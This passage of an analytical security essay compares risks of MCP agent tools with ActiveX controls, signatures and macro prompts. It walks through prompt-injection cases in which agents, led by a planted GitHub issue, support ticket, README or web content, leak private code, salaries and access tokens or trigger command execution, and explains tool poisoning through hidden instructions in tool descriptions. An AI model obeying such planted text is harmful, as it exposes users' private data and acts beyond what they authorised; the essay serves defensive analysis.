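A company can't assume that switching its agent to a newer or more capable model will make the agent harder to fool. In the Shade test without a filter, the attacker succeeded in 31 scenarios against Fable 5.1 but in 7 against Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model. On FrontierBreach, Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3, at 50.0% compared with 31.4%.

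Even a very low success rate matters when an attack is very easy to repeat. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 5 of 7,124 runs, or about 0.07%. At that rate, an attacker who sent one e-mail to ten thousand inboxes read by agents would hijack about seven of the agents, without needing to know in advance which ones. A real e-mail could do much better or worse than this average.

The training reply therefore shows only that a model can be reasonably safe for many tasks, especially with filters and limited access. It doesn't establish safety for untrusted data in Lippert's sense, which requires that no input can cause harm. The script engine surely had bugs and fell short of this standard too, but when Microsoft fixed a bug, the input that had triggered it stopped working. Developers who train a model against one wording can only measure how often other wordings still work. OpenAI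 acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

These facts show that the model can't be the only safeguard against a stranger's text causing a harmful call. Remote MCP's article concludes from the same facts that secure tool calling is impossible with current models, which is too strong.

### Leaks and break-ins

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that an agent using GitHub's official MCP server could leak private code and personal information. The researchers posted an issue, a public report about a project, that asked the agent to write about the project's author and list the author's other repositories. A user then asked the agent to look at the project's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, went through the user's private repositories and put details from them in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could read. The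 details included the user's salary and plans to move abroad.

The GitHub attack relied on prompt injection alone. The server carried out the agent's requests, and the user's access token covered both the private repositories and the public one. Even a patched server could not have distinguished this pull request from one the user wanted. The attack was a demonstration with prepared accounts, but any attacker able to post an issue could have tried the same attack.

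In the summer of 2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack against Supabase, a database service. It set up a customer support system and submitted a ticket containing instructions for the coding assistant Cursor. When a developer asked Cursor to show the latest tickets, the agent read the instructions and queried a private table of access tokens. It then posted the tokens as a reply to the ticket, where the attacker could see them.

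Rules in Supabase's database stopped customers and support staff from reading the private table, but the agent connected through an administrative role that bypassed those rules. This attack was prompt injection too, and it made the agent a confused deputy. A read-only connection would have stopped the agent from posting the tokens in the ticket.

In the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 release announcement, Supabase's head of product said the new version would let Supabase's tools ask users before acting. His examples were creating a project that costs money and running a query that deletes data. Neither check would have caught the support ticket attack, which read one table and added a row to another.

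The next case combined prompt injection with ordinary programming errors. In January 2026 the security company Cyata published three flaws in Anthropic's official server for Git, the program that developers use to track changes to code. The server could create a repository in any folder, did not properly confine itself to the repository the user had chosen, and passed some arguments to Git without checking them. Cyata showed that an attacker could run commands on the user's computer if the agent also had Anthropic's filesystem server:

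1. The agent reads planted instructions, for example in a project's README file.
2. It uses the Git server to create a repository in a folder where the filesystem server can write.
3. It uses the filesystem server to write a settings file for that repository. Git allows such a file to name a program that processes other files as the user adds them.
4. It uses the Git server to add a file, and Git runs the attacker's program.

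Neither server offered a tool for running commands, but combining the two was dangerous. The CERT Coordination Center workshop had warned of the same danger in combining the functions of a single ActiveX control. Anthropic fixed the flaws and removed the tool for creating repositories. These changes blocked this attack but could not stop the model from following instructions in a README file.

OX Security's April 2026 disclosure concerned how hosts start local servers. The host's settings contain a command, and Anthropic's development kits run that command to launch the server. OX pointed out that the command runs whether or not it starts a real MCP server. An attacker who can change the settings can therefore run any program. OX found AI products that let outsiders change them, some through web forms for adding a server.

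Most of what OX found was ordinary command execution, which did not require a model to misread anything. One attack, on the coding editor Windsurf, did begin with prompt injection. Hostile web content could lead the agent to add a malicious server to its own settings, and the editor would then start that server.

Anthropic declined to change the protocol, replying that the behaviour was expected and that developers were responsible for checking what reached the launch command. Raymond Chen had defended Windows functions in much the same way. The defence is persuasive when people edit settings on their own computers, since they can already run programs there. It is less persuasive for a protocol whose kits many other companies build into products, because each company has to recognise the danger and guard against it separately. Microsoft had left developers of ActiveX controls in a similar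 position.

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 was much larger but fits the pattern less clearly. The FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's investigation, months of preparation included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that this tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

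The attackers repurposed, in the broad sense, a legitimate tool with inside access. The theft was also prompt injection, like the GitHub and Supabase cases, if they took control of the tool by planting text that it read. If they instead logged in with an employee's account, they could have misused any internal program the same way. The theft is good evidence that an internal agent can be worth hijacking, but a weak basis for conclusions about MCP.

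### Is MCP the right comparison?

Remote MCP's article argues that criticism of MCP misses the real problem, which is a weakness in tool calling generally that MCP only made more visible. Researchers found security problems in ChatGPT's plugins soon after they launched in March 2023, more than a year before Anthropic released the protocol. When Google connected its Bard chatbot to users' accounts that September, researchers used prompt injection to extract private documents and e-mails.

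In 2026, Aonan Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that the same kind of injected text worked against coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. infosecge's *Comment and Control* explains that the attacks arrived through ordinary GitHub content, so the attackers needed no servers of their own. The three companies had built their products separately, but each had connected a model to content that strangers could write.

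This objection to blaming MCP for prompt injection is sound, but the comparison with ActiveX still largely holds. COM did not make FileSystemObject dangerous either, but it did make the object easy to reach. MCP likewise makes it easy to connect a tool to many models, including tools whose makers never considered hostile callers. Remote MCP's article acknowledges that the protocol multiplies existing dangers. It cites a flaw in Anthropic's example SQLite server that affected more than 5,000 downstream implementations before Anthropic archived the code.

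The blog windshock proposes a different ancestor, the remote procedure call, which lets a program ask another computer to run a function. Java's version, RMI, and the web-based XML-RPC repeatedly let attackers run code on a machine by sending it a message. On this view, the main danger of MCP is that a harmless-looking settings file can contain a command that the host runs, not prompt injection. A developer might copy the file from a web page, receive it with a shared project or accept it on an AI assistant's recommendation.

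windshock also warns about servers that listen for connections without asking who is calling. Developers often assume that a program on their own computer is out of reach, but a web page can sometimes send requests to it through the browser. This happened with MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers. Before its developers fixed it in 2025, a malicious web site could use it to run commands on a developer's machine. Of all the flaws connected with MCP, this one is probably the most like ActiveX, since a page reached privileged local software and no language model was involved.

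Remote procedure calls are the better precedent for MCP Inspector and most of what OX Security found. They explain much less about the GitHub and Supabase leaks, in which the user had chosen the settings and the user's own agent made the request. This difference affects which repairs are worth making, because a server that verifies its caller can keep out a hostile web site but will still accept requests from a hijacked agent.

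The protocol's maintainers have so far concentrated on verifying callers. In its August roadmap, Model Context Protocol (2026) makes agent identity and authorisation the security priority and does not mention prompt injection. The planned work would help servers recognise agents that run in the cloud, and would let an agent give its assistants narrower permissions than its own. Narrower permissions would limit what an injected instruction could do. According to the roadmap, more agents now act for users who aren't present. In those cases there may be nobody to ask before a suspicious call.

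### WebMCP and the reversed direction of calls

ActiveX let a web page call functions on the user's computer. WebMCP, a proposed browser standard, lets an agent in the browser call functions on the web page. Engineers at Google and Microsoft developed it through a World Wide Web Consortium group, and Google opened an early preview in Chrome in February 2026. An airline's page could offer a tool for finding flights, with a name, a description and a list of parameters such as the date and destination. The agent would call the tool instead of working out which boxes to fill in and buttons to click.

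This is much safer for the user's computer because the tool is JavaScript that runs inside the page, under the same browser restrictions as the page's other scripts. Offering a tool gives the page no new access to the user's files or to other programs.

The site takes on more of the risk, because the page is often logged in as the user and its tools can place orders, change a delivery address or send messages from the user's account. If an agent has a shop open in one tab and reads a malicious review in another, the review could induce it to order something from the shop. The shop would receive a valid request from the user's own browser. This resembles cross-site request forgery, in which one site causes the browser to send another site a request that the user did not intend. The usual defence against cross-site request forgery is a secret value that only the site's own pages can supply,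 but it doesn't help here because the agent is calling the tool from the shop's own page.

The agent and its user are still exposed to the page, even though the agent now calls the page's functions. A malicious site can put instructions in a tool's description or results, just as an MCP server can, and the agent may also have tools for mail or files.

A tool can also collect information through its parameters. A clothing shop's search tool might have parameters for the customer's age, location and income, and a helpful agent that knows these details could fill them in. The shop would learn things the customer never typed into its search box, without needing a hidden instruction or a programming error.

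## Safety labels and signatures supplied by the software's own maker

Internet Explorer could not determine whether an ActiveX control was safe for web pages to use, so it relied on a declaration from the control's maker. Makers could also sign a control to show who had published it. Agent tools now come with similar declarations, and Microsoft has announced it will require signatures on the MCP servers that Windows lists for agents.

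### How a control declared itself safe

The maker of a control could promise that it was "safe for scripting", which Eric Lippert called safe for untrusted callers. The maker could also promise that it was "safe for initialisation", which was roughly what Lippert called safe for untrusted data. This second promise covered the data that a page supplies when it first displays a control, such as the text for a text box.

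A maker could record the promises in the Windows registry or build them into the control through IObjectSafety, a pair of functions that the browser could call. Johns (1996) explained in *Signing and Marking ActiveX Controls*, an article for Microsoft's developers, that IObjectSafety also let a control have two modes. For example, a spreadsheet control might write files for a desktop program but only read them for a web page.

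Microsoft later published the order of Internet Explorer's checks:

1. If the control had a kill bit, a registry setting that blocks a particular control, the browser did not load it.
2. Otherwise, the browser loaded the control and looked for IObjectSafety. If the control had it, the browser used it to find out which promises the maker had made.
3. If the control did not have IObjectSafety, the browser looked for the promises in the registry.

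Internet Explorer let a page display an ActiveX control and give it data if the control's maker had declared it safe for initialisation. Scripts could call the control's functions only if the maker had declared it safe for scripting. By default, the browser unloaded a control that had neither declaration.

In early 2008, security mailing lists carried reports of dangerous functions in two Microsoft controls. Microsoft had not declared the first, which belonged to the database program Visual FoxPro, safe for either initialisation or scripting. The second was a text box with a SaveFile function. Microsoft had declared it safe for initialisation but not for scripting, so a page could fill the box with text but could not make it save anything. Microsoft concluded that attackers could not exploit either control through Internet Explorer's default settings. In this case the labelling was accurate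 and kept web pages from using the dangerous functions.

These checks did not test whether a control's claim to be safe was true. Johns published the code of a sample control, StopLite, which reported both kinds of safety every time a browser called IObjectSafety. He had first confirmed, among other things, that StopLite did not touch the user's files and that it corrected invalid input. Another developer could copy his code without doing that work, and the new control would still report both kinds of safety.

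Developers also had an incentive to add the labels, because without them scripts on their own pages failed at Internet Explorer's high security setting, then the default, and users at the medium setting saw warnings. Johns's article opens with the heading "I Don't Want All Those Security Dialog Boxes!" and recommends labels and a signature to avoid them. He warned developers never to label an unsafe control as safe, but admitted that they might be tempted to if they lacked its source code. The label applied on every web page, so a developer who had tested a control on only one page was also vouching for it on pages that an attacker might write.

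### Dishonest makers and mistaken ones

Microsoft (1996) acknowledged in its development kit that a control "can lie" about being safe for scripting. It argued that this made little difference, because a malicious maker could put harmful code in the control itself and would not need a script to trigger it.

An honest maker could label a useful control safe and be wrong. Strangers could then call the control's functions on the computers of people who trusted only the maker. A malicious maker gained no new power by putting a false label on a hostile control.

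The Kak virus exploited scriptlet.typelib, a control that Microsoft had labelled safe for scripting. Kak arrived as a script in the body of an e-mail and used the control to save a file that Windows would run the next time it started. Dormann and Plakosh's *Vulnerability Detection in ActiveX Controls through Automated Fuzz Testing* (2008), a study from the CERT Coordination Center, reports that another attack, BubbleBoy, exploited the same control. The makers of scriptlet.typelib had no reason to lie about its safety, and neither did the makers of the Office 2000 UA control.

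### What Dranzer found in controls labelled safe

Dormann and Plakosh wanted to know how common such mistakes were, so they collected download addresses from reports that people had posted on web forums when seeking help with their computers. They obtained 5,956 controls from these addresses. The makers had labelled 3,097 of them (52%) safe for scripting, safe for initialisation or both.

The researchers tested these controls with Dranzer, a program they built for *fuzz testing*, which means feeding software malformed input to see whether it fails. Dranzer supplied a string of about 10,000 x's where a function expected text, and −1 where it expected a whole number. It also put similar values in web pages as starting data for the controls.

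Of the 3,097 controls labelled safe, 705 (23%) crashed and another 613 (20%) stopped responding. Dormann and Plakosh judged from the crash reports that 284 of the crashing controls, or 9% of all those labelled, were probably exploitable. In some cases the control had tried to use a memory address made up of the numerical code for the letter x, so text from a web page could determine where the program looked in memory. An attacker can often use this to run code.

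The 9% figure may not hold for ActiveX controls generally. People often posted the forum reports because they suspected spyware, so the sample probably included more badly made or unwanted software than an average computer. The researchers also did not write a working attack for each crash. But Dranzer looked only for the simplest errors and called each control's functions in a single order, so it surely missed some flaws.

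Dranzer looked for crashes, so it could not have caught scriptlet.typelib. A crash is always a failure, but a function that writes a file may be doing exactly what its maker intended. Dranzer could list the functions that a control offered to scripts, but their names were a poor guide to which were dangerous. Dormann and Plakosh pointed out that a function called DownloadAndExecute might be safe and one called S might be dangerous. Some makers also restricted their controls to particular web sites, so an attacker might be unable to call a function that looked dangerous. A person had to call each function and watch what happened to the files, the registry and the network.

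The problem lasted as long as the controls were in use. In Microsoft's 2016 post *Never Thought I'd Still be Dealing with This*, a security specialist described customers who still used their own vulnerable controls. He provided a short program to find controls that implement IObjectSafety, but said readers would then have to review every function by hand.

### What a signature proved

Authenticode was Microsoft's system for signing downloaded code. A company such as VeriSign verified a publisher's identity and sold it a certificate, which the publisher used to sign the control. The browser could then show the publisher's name and detect whether the file had changed since it was signed. Johns gave the price in 1996 as $20 a year for individuals and $400 for companies, which also needed a credit rating from Dun and Bradstreet.

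Fred McLain, a programmer, posted an ActiveX control called Exploder on his web site on 17 June 1996. It shut down Windows 95 and, on computers with power-saving hardware, switched off the machine. By 23 August he had signed it with an individual publisher's certificate from VeriSign. Internet Explorer would then correctly present Exploder as genuine, unaltered software from Fred McLain, even though running it would shut down the user's computer.

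Microsoft's *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) conceded that Authenticode could not show that software was free of bugs or malicious intent. Microsoft argued that Authenticode's value lay in accountability, because a user who disliked what Exploder did would know whom to contact and, in extreme cases, whom to take action against. It said publishers who knew this would take more care.

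This argument was reasonable for companies with reputations to protect, and it may help explain why the experts at the CERT Coordination Center workshop four years later knew of so few openly malicious controls. It was weaker for anyone who used a false identity or lived outside the jurisdiction of the user's courts. Accountability also came only after the damage, and a control with the user's full powers could delete the evidence of its origin.

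Even an honest publisher's signature did not show that a control was safe. The workshop's experts noted that the signer might be no better than the user at judging a control's safety. They wanted users to be able to decide based on what a control could do, but Authenticode showed users only the control's presumed source.

Fixing an ActiveX control did not cancel the signature on the flawed version, so attackers could still offer that version from a hostile web page. If visitors had earlier chosen to trust everything from that publisher, the browser installed it without asking. To prevent this, someone had to block the old control itself, for example with a kill bit.

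Office 2000 extended signatures to macros. At its high security setting, Word ran only macros signed by a publisher the user trusted. This kept out anonymous macro viruses such as Melissa, but a trusted company's signed macro could still contain mistakes. The protection also depended on a setting that other software could change. When the UA control selected "Low" in Word's security dialog, Word no longer required a signature.

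### Tool annotations in MCP

MCP's closest equivalent of the safety label is the *tool annotation*, a server's own statement about one of its tools. The protocol gained annotations in March 2025. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four that bear on risk, each with a cautious default:

| Annotation | Question it answers | Assumed if missing | Possible use by the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation |
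| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something? | Yes | Show a warning |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside systems? | Yes | Check the results for untrusted content |

When the maintainers reviewed the original proposal, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The resulting specification calls annotations hints and requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

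The exception for trusted servers is broad in practice, because each host decides which servers to trust, and the maintainers report that most hosts treat installation as the sign of trust. On those hosts, a user who installs a server also accepts its annotations. Similarly, a user who trusted a company enough to install its ActiveX control relied on a safety label that they had probably never seen.

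The maintainers write that "an untrusted server can lie," the same admission Microsoft made in 1996. Microsoft's reason for not worrying is still fairly persuasive for a local server, which normally runs with the user's permissions and can delete files without waiting for a tool call. It is less persuasive for a remote server, which has access only to what the host sends it. If a remote server falsely labels a tool read-only, the host may skip the confirmation prompt where the user would have noticed private data in the arguments.

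Even a true annotation means less than "safe for scripting" did, because none of the four means that a tool is safe regardless of who controls the call. An attacker can still plant text that makes an agent read private records with a read-only tool, as in the attack on Supabase's customer support system. The maintainers give the example of an e-mail search tool, whose danger depends on what else the agent can do.

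The cautious defaults would help if hosts enforced them. Internet Explorer applied its default to every unlabelled control, but MCP hosts vary in how strictly they follow theirs. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) points out that an annotation protects the user only if it makes the host prompt them. According to the maintainers, no host yet displays annotations in its approval prompts. They advise developers to rely on sandboxes and network controls for anything that needs a guarantee.

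Many makers do not supply annotations. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official MCP registry. Of these tools, 74% had at least one annotation, but one publisher had supplied 45% of all the tools and filled in every field on each. Of the other publishers' tools, 47% had no annotations. Only 3.1% of all tools carried a meaningful warning that they were destructive. The researchers did not call any tools, so they could not tell how many destructive ones lacked the warning.

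### When descriptions and code disagree

The plain-language descriptions of MCP tools can also be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and found inconsistencies in 1,907 tools (9.9%). Such tools appeared on 35% of the servers.

The most common fault was a description that overstated what the code did. One tool, described as a way to "execute SQL queries safely" on a salaries database, ran any command it received and saved the changes. Another, according to its description, would ask for the user's approval before placing an order on a financial exchange, but it placed the order immediately. A third, described as converting PDF files locally, sent them to an outside service.

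Some of these descriptions may have been deliberately deceptive, but Shi and colleagues did not try to establish intent. They suggest that many had ordinary causes, such as a developer changing the code and forgetting to update the description. A model that relies on the word "safely" will make the same mistake whether or not the developer meant to deceive.

Their detection program gave a language model each tool's description and code. It asked the model once whether the two were consistent and once whether they were inconsistent, because the wording of the question biased the answer. If the replies conflicted, it asked the model to weigh the reasons for each. On 400 real examples that the researchers had checked by hand, the program found 97% of the inconsistent tools, and 96% of the tools it flagged were in fact inconsistent. Dranzer had no comparable way to determine what a function was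 for.

The method needs the source code, which the makers of remote servers often keep private. It also tests only whether a tool's description is accurate, so an unsafe tool that deletes any file would pass if its description stated this. Registries could still use it to catch false descriptions before they publish a server.

### Descriptions that contain instructions

A maker can also attack by putting instructions to the model in a tool's description, which is called *tool poisoning*. Suppose a server offers a calculator whose description includes an instruction to read a file of passwords before each calculation and copy the contents into an extra parameter called "sidenote". When a user asks for a sum, the model reads the file with another tool, and the host sends the passwords to the calculator's maker along with the numbers.

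A false ActiveX safety label could not make a different control do anything, but an MCP description can affect other servers' tools because the model reads all the descriptions together. This further weakens Microsoft's 1996 argument. The maker of a hostile control did not need a script, because the control was already running on the user's computer. The maker of a remote server may have no code there, but can use the agent's other tools through a poisoned description.

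Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested four kinds of tool poisoning against seven hosts. Five of the seven passed tool descriptions to the model without checking them. All but one host ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet some stopped attacks that others let through. A host's developers can therefore reduce the danger without waiting for a better model.

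Scanning tool descriptions for suspicious instructions is worthwhile, but like other filters for ordinary language, it can be evaded. Legitimate descriptions also contain instructions for the model, such as to convert dates to a particular format or call another tool first, and an attacker can try to make a harmful request resemble one of these.

### Definitions that change after approval

Even a careful review of a tool's definition (its description and parameters) may be out of date by the time the agent uses the tool. Altering a signed ActiveX control invalidated its signature, but a remote MCP server runs on its maker's computers, and the maker can change its tools at any time.

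*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a server that presents a harmless definition, then changes the parameters or their meaning before the agent makes a call. It also describes a hostile server that gives a tool the same name as a legitimate one, so that the host sends it calls meant for the other server. Neither attack requires a flaw in the original tool. Under the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 revision, a server's tool list no longer varies from one connection to the next (*Key Changes*, 2026), but the maker can still change the list for everyone.

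A host can defend against such changes by saving the definition that the user approved and refusing to use the tool if the definition later differs. For a local server, a developer can also pin the version, which means installing one exact release instead of whichever is newest. But a pinned server will not receive security fixes until someone approves an update, and users who are asked to approve every small change may stop reading the requests.

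Pinning a remote server's definition also doesn't stop the maker from changing the server's code. The maker of a PDF converter could start keeping copies of users' documents without altering the description. Authenticode covered the program that would run on the user's machine, but a signature on a definition can't cover a program running elsewhere.

### Registries and signed servers

Microsoft has drawn on several of these ideas for Windows. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) announced five requirements for any server that wants a place in the Windows registry of MCP servers (which is separate from the settings database of the same name):

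1. The maker must sign the code, so that Microsoft can verify its origin and revoke it if necessary.
2. The server must not change its tool definitions while it is running.
3. The interfaces it exposes must undergo security testing.
4. The server must have a package identity, which lets Windows recognise it.
5. The maker must declare which privileges the server needs.

The second requirement is strict. According to Microsoft's *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle*, which covers a pre-release version, the maker must list every tool in the server's package, and the list must match what the server returns when it runs. If a name, description or parameter differs, the server will no longer run in Windows's default mode.

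Microsoft said that these requirements would prevent attacks such as tool poisoning. They should stop a maker from adding hidden instructions to a description after registration. A maker can still sign a package whose description was malicious from the start, as McLain signed Exploder, and then only the security testing might catch it. But the 2025 design relies much less on signatures than Authenticode did. Microsoft plans to run registered servers in a contained session by default, with access only to approved resources, so a signed server does not automatically get all the user's powers.

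Metere's proposal addresses a different question, namely whether a host should use a particular server at all. He built it for Enclawed, his company's agent software, and it works like this:

1. Before using any tools, the host fetches a small signed file from a standard address on the server. The file identifies the server and its publisher and states how sensitive the data it handles may be.
2. The host looks for the signer's public key in its own list of trusted keys, which nobody can change while the host is running.
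3. The host verifies the signature and confirms that the signer has authority to approve that level of sensitivity.
4. The host compares the server's level with the level the task requires. If the file names particular addresses, it also checks that the server is at one of them.
5. For each tool call, the host consults a list of permitted tools that its operator has drawn up for that server. It refuses every other tool.

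The third and fifth steps improve on "safe for scripting". A server's maker cannot grant itself a high level of trust, because the host decides whose signature counts. The operator can also accept one tool and reject another on the same server, whereas Internet Explorer had to let scripts use all of a control or none of it. In Metere's example of Google's Gmail server, the operator lets the agent search messages and write drafts, and the host blocks a request to delete everything before it is sent. Google does not publish a signed file for this system, so for Gmail Enclawed relies on a signed extension at the host's end.

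In Metere's tests, which included forged files and altered tool names that a language model had generated, the system refused every attack. The tests show that the checks work as designed, but they do not measure how much harm the checks would prevent. The stricter behaviour applies only in one edition of Enclawed, and the open edition just issues warnings.

Metere acknowledges that the design does not stop an approved server from misusing the tools it is allowed and does not examine the content that passes through them. An attacker's e-mail could still lead the agent to search the user's messages, which would be serious if another tool could send out the results. Metere also leaves revoking individual files to future work. Until they can be revoked, a server found to be flawed could keep presenting its old signed file, much as an attacker could reuse an old signed control.

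### How many tools and skills are malicious or flawed

The share of software that is malicious varies greatly between registries. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 agent skills from two community registries, neither of which vetted what it listed. An automated scan flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran these in isolated containers stocked with fake passwords and watched for behaviour such as attempts to steal them. After reviewing 762 by hand, they confirmed 157 as malicious, about 0.16% of the total. One attacker, who imitated well-known brands, accounted for 54% of the malicious skills. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

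The problem was far worse in ClawHub, another public registry. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that one campaign planted more than 800 malicious skills there, about 20% of the registry. Li and colleagues report at least 1,184 malicious skills from a February 2026 campaign, probably the same one.

| Study | What it examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormann and Plakosh | 3,097 ActiveX controls labelled safe | Crashes that looked exploitable | 9.2% |
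| Shi and colleagues | 19,200 MCP tools | Descriptions that did not match the code | 9.9% |
| Hasan and colleagues, cited by Huang and colleagues | 1,899 open-source MCP servers | Tool poisoning | 5.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 agent skills | Confirmed malicious skills | 0.16% |
| Cisco, cited by *SKILLLITE* | The ClawHub registry | Malicious skills | About 20% |
| An earlier survey, cited by Li and colleagues | 42,447 agent skills | At least one security flaw | 26.1% |

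These shares measure different things, and none is the chance that a typical user will install something harmful. Liu and colleagues did not run the 94,093 skills that passed their first scan, so the true share in their registries is probably higher than 0.16%. They also caution that the 26.1% figure comes from risky patterns in code and instructions, which may not be malicious or exploitable. The number of installations can matter more than the number of bad entries. Li and colleagues report that one campaign in July 2026 reached more than 1.7 million installations and collected login keys from developers' computers.

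Signatures would have done little against the most common trick on ClawHub. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from there and found that 86% presented an apparently harmless task but required the user or agent to install something else first. The attack came through that fake prerequisite, which a valid signature on the skill would not have covered. However, a registry that checked publishers' identities might have made it harder for one attacker to upload hundreds of skills.

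A skill can be dangerous even if its maker means no harm, a risk that Microsoft overlooked in 1996. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) draws attention to well-intentioned skills that give an agent more power than it needs. It cites a study of 473 popular skills in which Nöther and colleagues looked for settings and circumstances that would lead each skill to carry out a malicious action, and found them for most of the skills.

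## Asking the user for permission

Labels and signatures left many cases undecided. In these cases, Internet Explorer often showed the user a *consent prompt*, a dialog for allowing or refusing an action. Office did the same for macros, and many agents do so for at least some tool calls.

A consent prompt protects people only if they notice it, understand what they would be allowing, know something relevant that the software does not, and are willing to refuse. If the software already has enough information to decide well, there is no reason to ask the user. Users know what they were trying to do, so someone whose agent is about to e-mail a report to an unfamiliar address can tell at once whether they wanted that. They are much less likely to know whether a video player from a small company can overwrite files.

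The experts at the 2000 workshop met this problem when they wrote advice for people who managed their own computers. Internet Explorer could run ActiveX controls freely, refuse to run them, or ask the user each time, a setting called "Prompt". The CERT Coordination Center cautioned that "Prompt" was not always effective because the safe answer was not always clear. It recommended "Administrator Approved" instead, under which the browser ran only the controls on an administrator's list. This gave the decision to somebody with more time and knowledge, but home users were normally their own administrators.

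Whether users refuse a permission request depends on what they would lose by refusing. In *The Lame Blame of ActiveX* (Seltzer, 2005), the columnist Larry Seltzer defended ActiveX, arguing that Internet Explorer warned users before installing a control and let them inspect its signature. He recalled a Sun employee demonstrating a malicious control at a Java conference in about 1997. The employee kept pressing Enter to close the warnings and never mentioned them to the audience. Seltzer fairly objected that this hid a real protection, but anyone impatient to see a web page could have dismissed the warnings in the same way.

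### From the macro warning to "Enable Content"

Word 97 warned users when a document contained macros and let them open it with the macros turned off. The warning did not describe what the macros did, so it looked the same for a virus as for an expense form. People who used macros at work had good reason to make a habit of enabling them.

Macro malware became rarer after 2000. Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) attributes this partly to malware becoming a business, because criminals then wanted programs that recorded keystrokes or stole card details, and macros were poorly suited to this. Office 2010 then added Protected View, which opens risky documents in a restricted mode where macros can't run. A reader had to click "Enable Editing" to leave Protected View and "Enable Content" to run the macros.

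Attackers returned to macros within a few years. By then most people had learned not to run programs that arrived by e-mail, but an invoice in Word format still seemed harmless. Attackers had also realised that a macro could download and start an ordinary malicious program instead of doing the difficult work itself.

Attackers still had to get past the permission buttons. Some used flaws in Word that let their code run without a click, until Microsoft fixed them. Others put a picture in the document telling the reader to press the button. Check Point Research calls this "CVE-0", a joke about the CVE numbers that identify software flaws, because no patch could fix it.

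Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* describes a typical case. An employee receives an e-mail with an interesting attachment, which opens in Protected View. He is safe while he stays there. But the document has a prominent instruction at the top to leave Protected View, and he follows it because he thinks this will let him read the contents.

Victims of malicious macro documents noticed the button that enabled macros, because the attacker had pointed it out, but they had no reliable explanation of what it did. Microsoft wrote the warning, but the attacker wrote the text beneath it and could give a plausible reason for ignoring it. Agents can recreate this problem if a model that has read an attacker's text also writes the explanation that the user sees before approving a tool call.

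In 2016, Microsoft found that 98% of the Office threats detected by its corporate e-mail protection used macros. This figure counts detected threats, many of which presumably never infected anyone. Check Point Research began collecting the "please enable" documents in early 2015 and found hundreds of thousands, most of which downloaded a malicious program called Emotet. When its researchers wrote software to read the text in the pictures, attackers altered the pictures so that only people could read it.

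Years of security advice did not solve the problem, because people who believed they had received a court summons wanted to read it. Office 2016 let companies block macros in documents from the internet, and users could not override the block from inside the document. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would make similar blocking the default for everyone.

### What repetition does to attention

Research on phones and browsers shows how permission prompts fail and when they work. Felt and colleagues studied Android's permission screens in 2012. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Android research as finding that users paid limited attention and had limited understanding. It also cites evidence of *habituation*, in which people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Anderson, Vance and colleagues have studied habituation with brain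 imaging.

The best evidence that prompts can work comes from browser warnings. Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field data showed that some of these warnings change what people do. A malware warning has several advantages over an ActiveX prompt. The browser has specific evidence against the site, most people rarely see such a warning, and going back is obviously the safe choice. Together, the Android and browser studies suggest that habituation is a reason to ask fewer and better questions rather than to stop asking.

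A much larger experiment with agents measured the effect of repetition directly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

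The testers had less to lose than a developer working on their own computer, so the study may overstate how often real users approve dangerous commands. Long sessions may also have tired the testers for reasons unrelated to the prompts. But most of them missed the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts.

People did better in a smaller study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise a simulated day of agent actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve each action allowed 96 of the 238 excessive actions they saw, or 40.3%.

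That is less than half the testers' approval rate, though the studies differ too much to show why. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, so they had little time to develop a habit of approving them, and more than a third of the prompts should have been refused. The actions were also easier to understand than a shell command.

### How often people approve an agent's calls

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the company was reporting 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a careful user would also have approved the great majority.

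The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which is a better sign that they were not reading the permission prompts. A plan describes the work in ordinary language while the user is already thinking about what they want, whereas a permission prompt often interrupts them later with a line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command.

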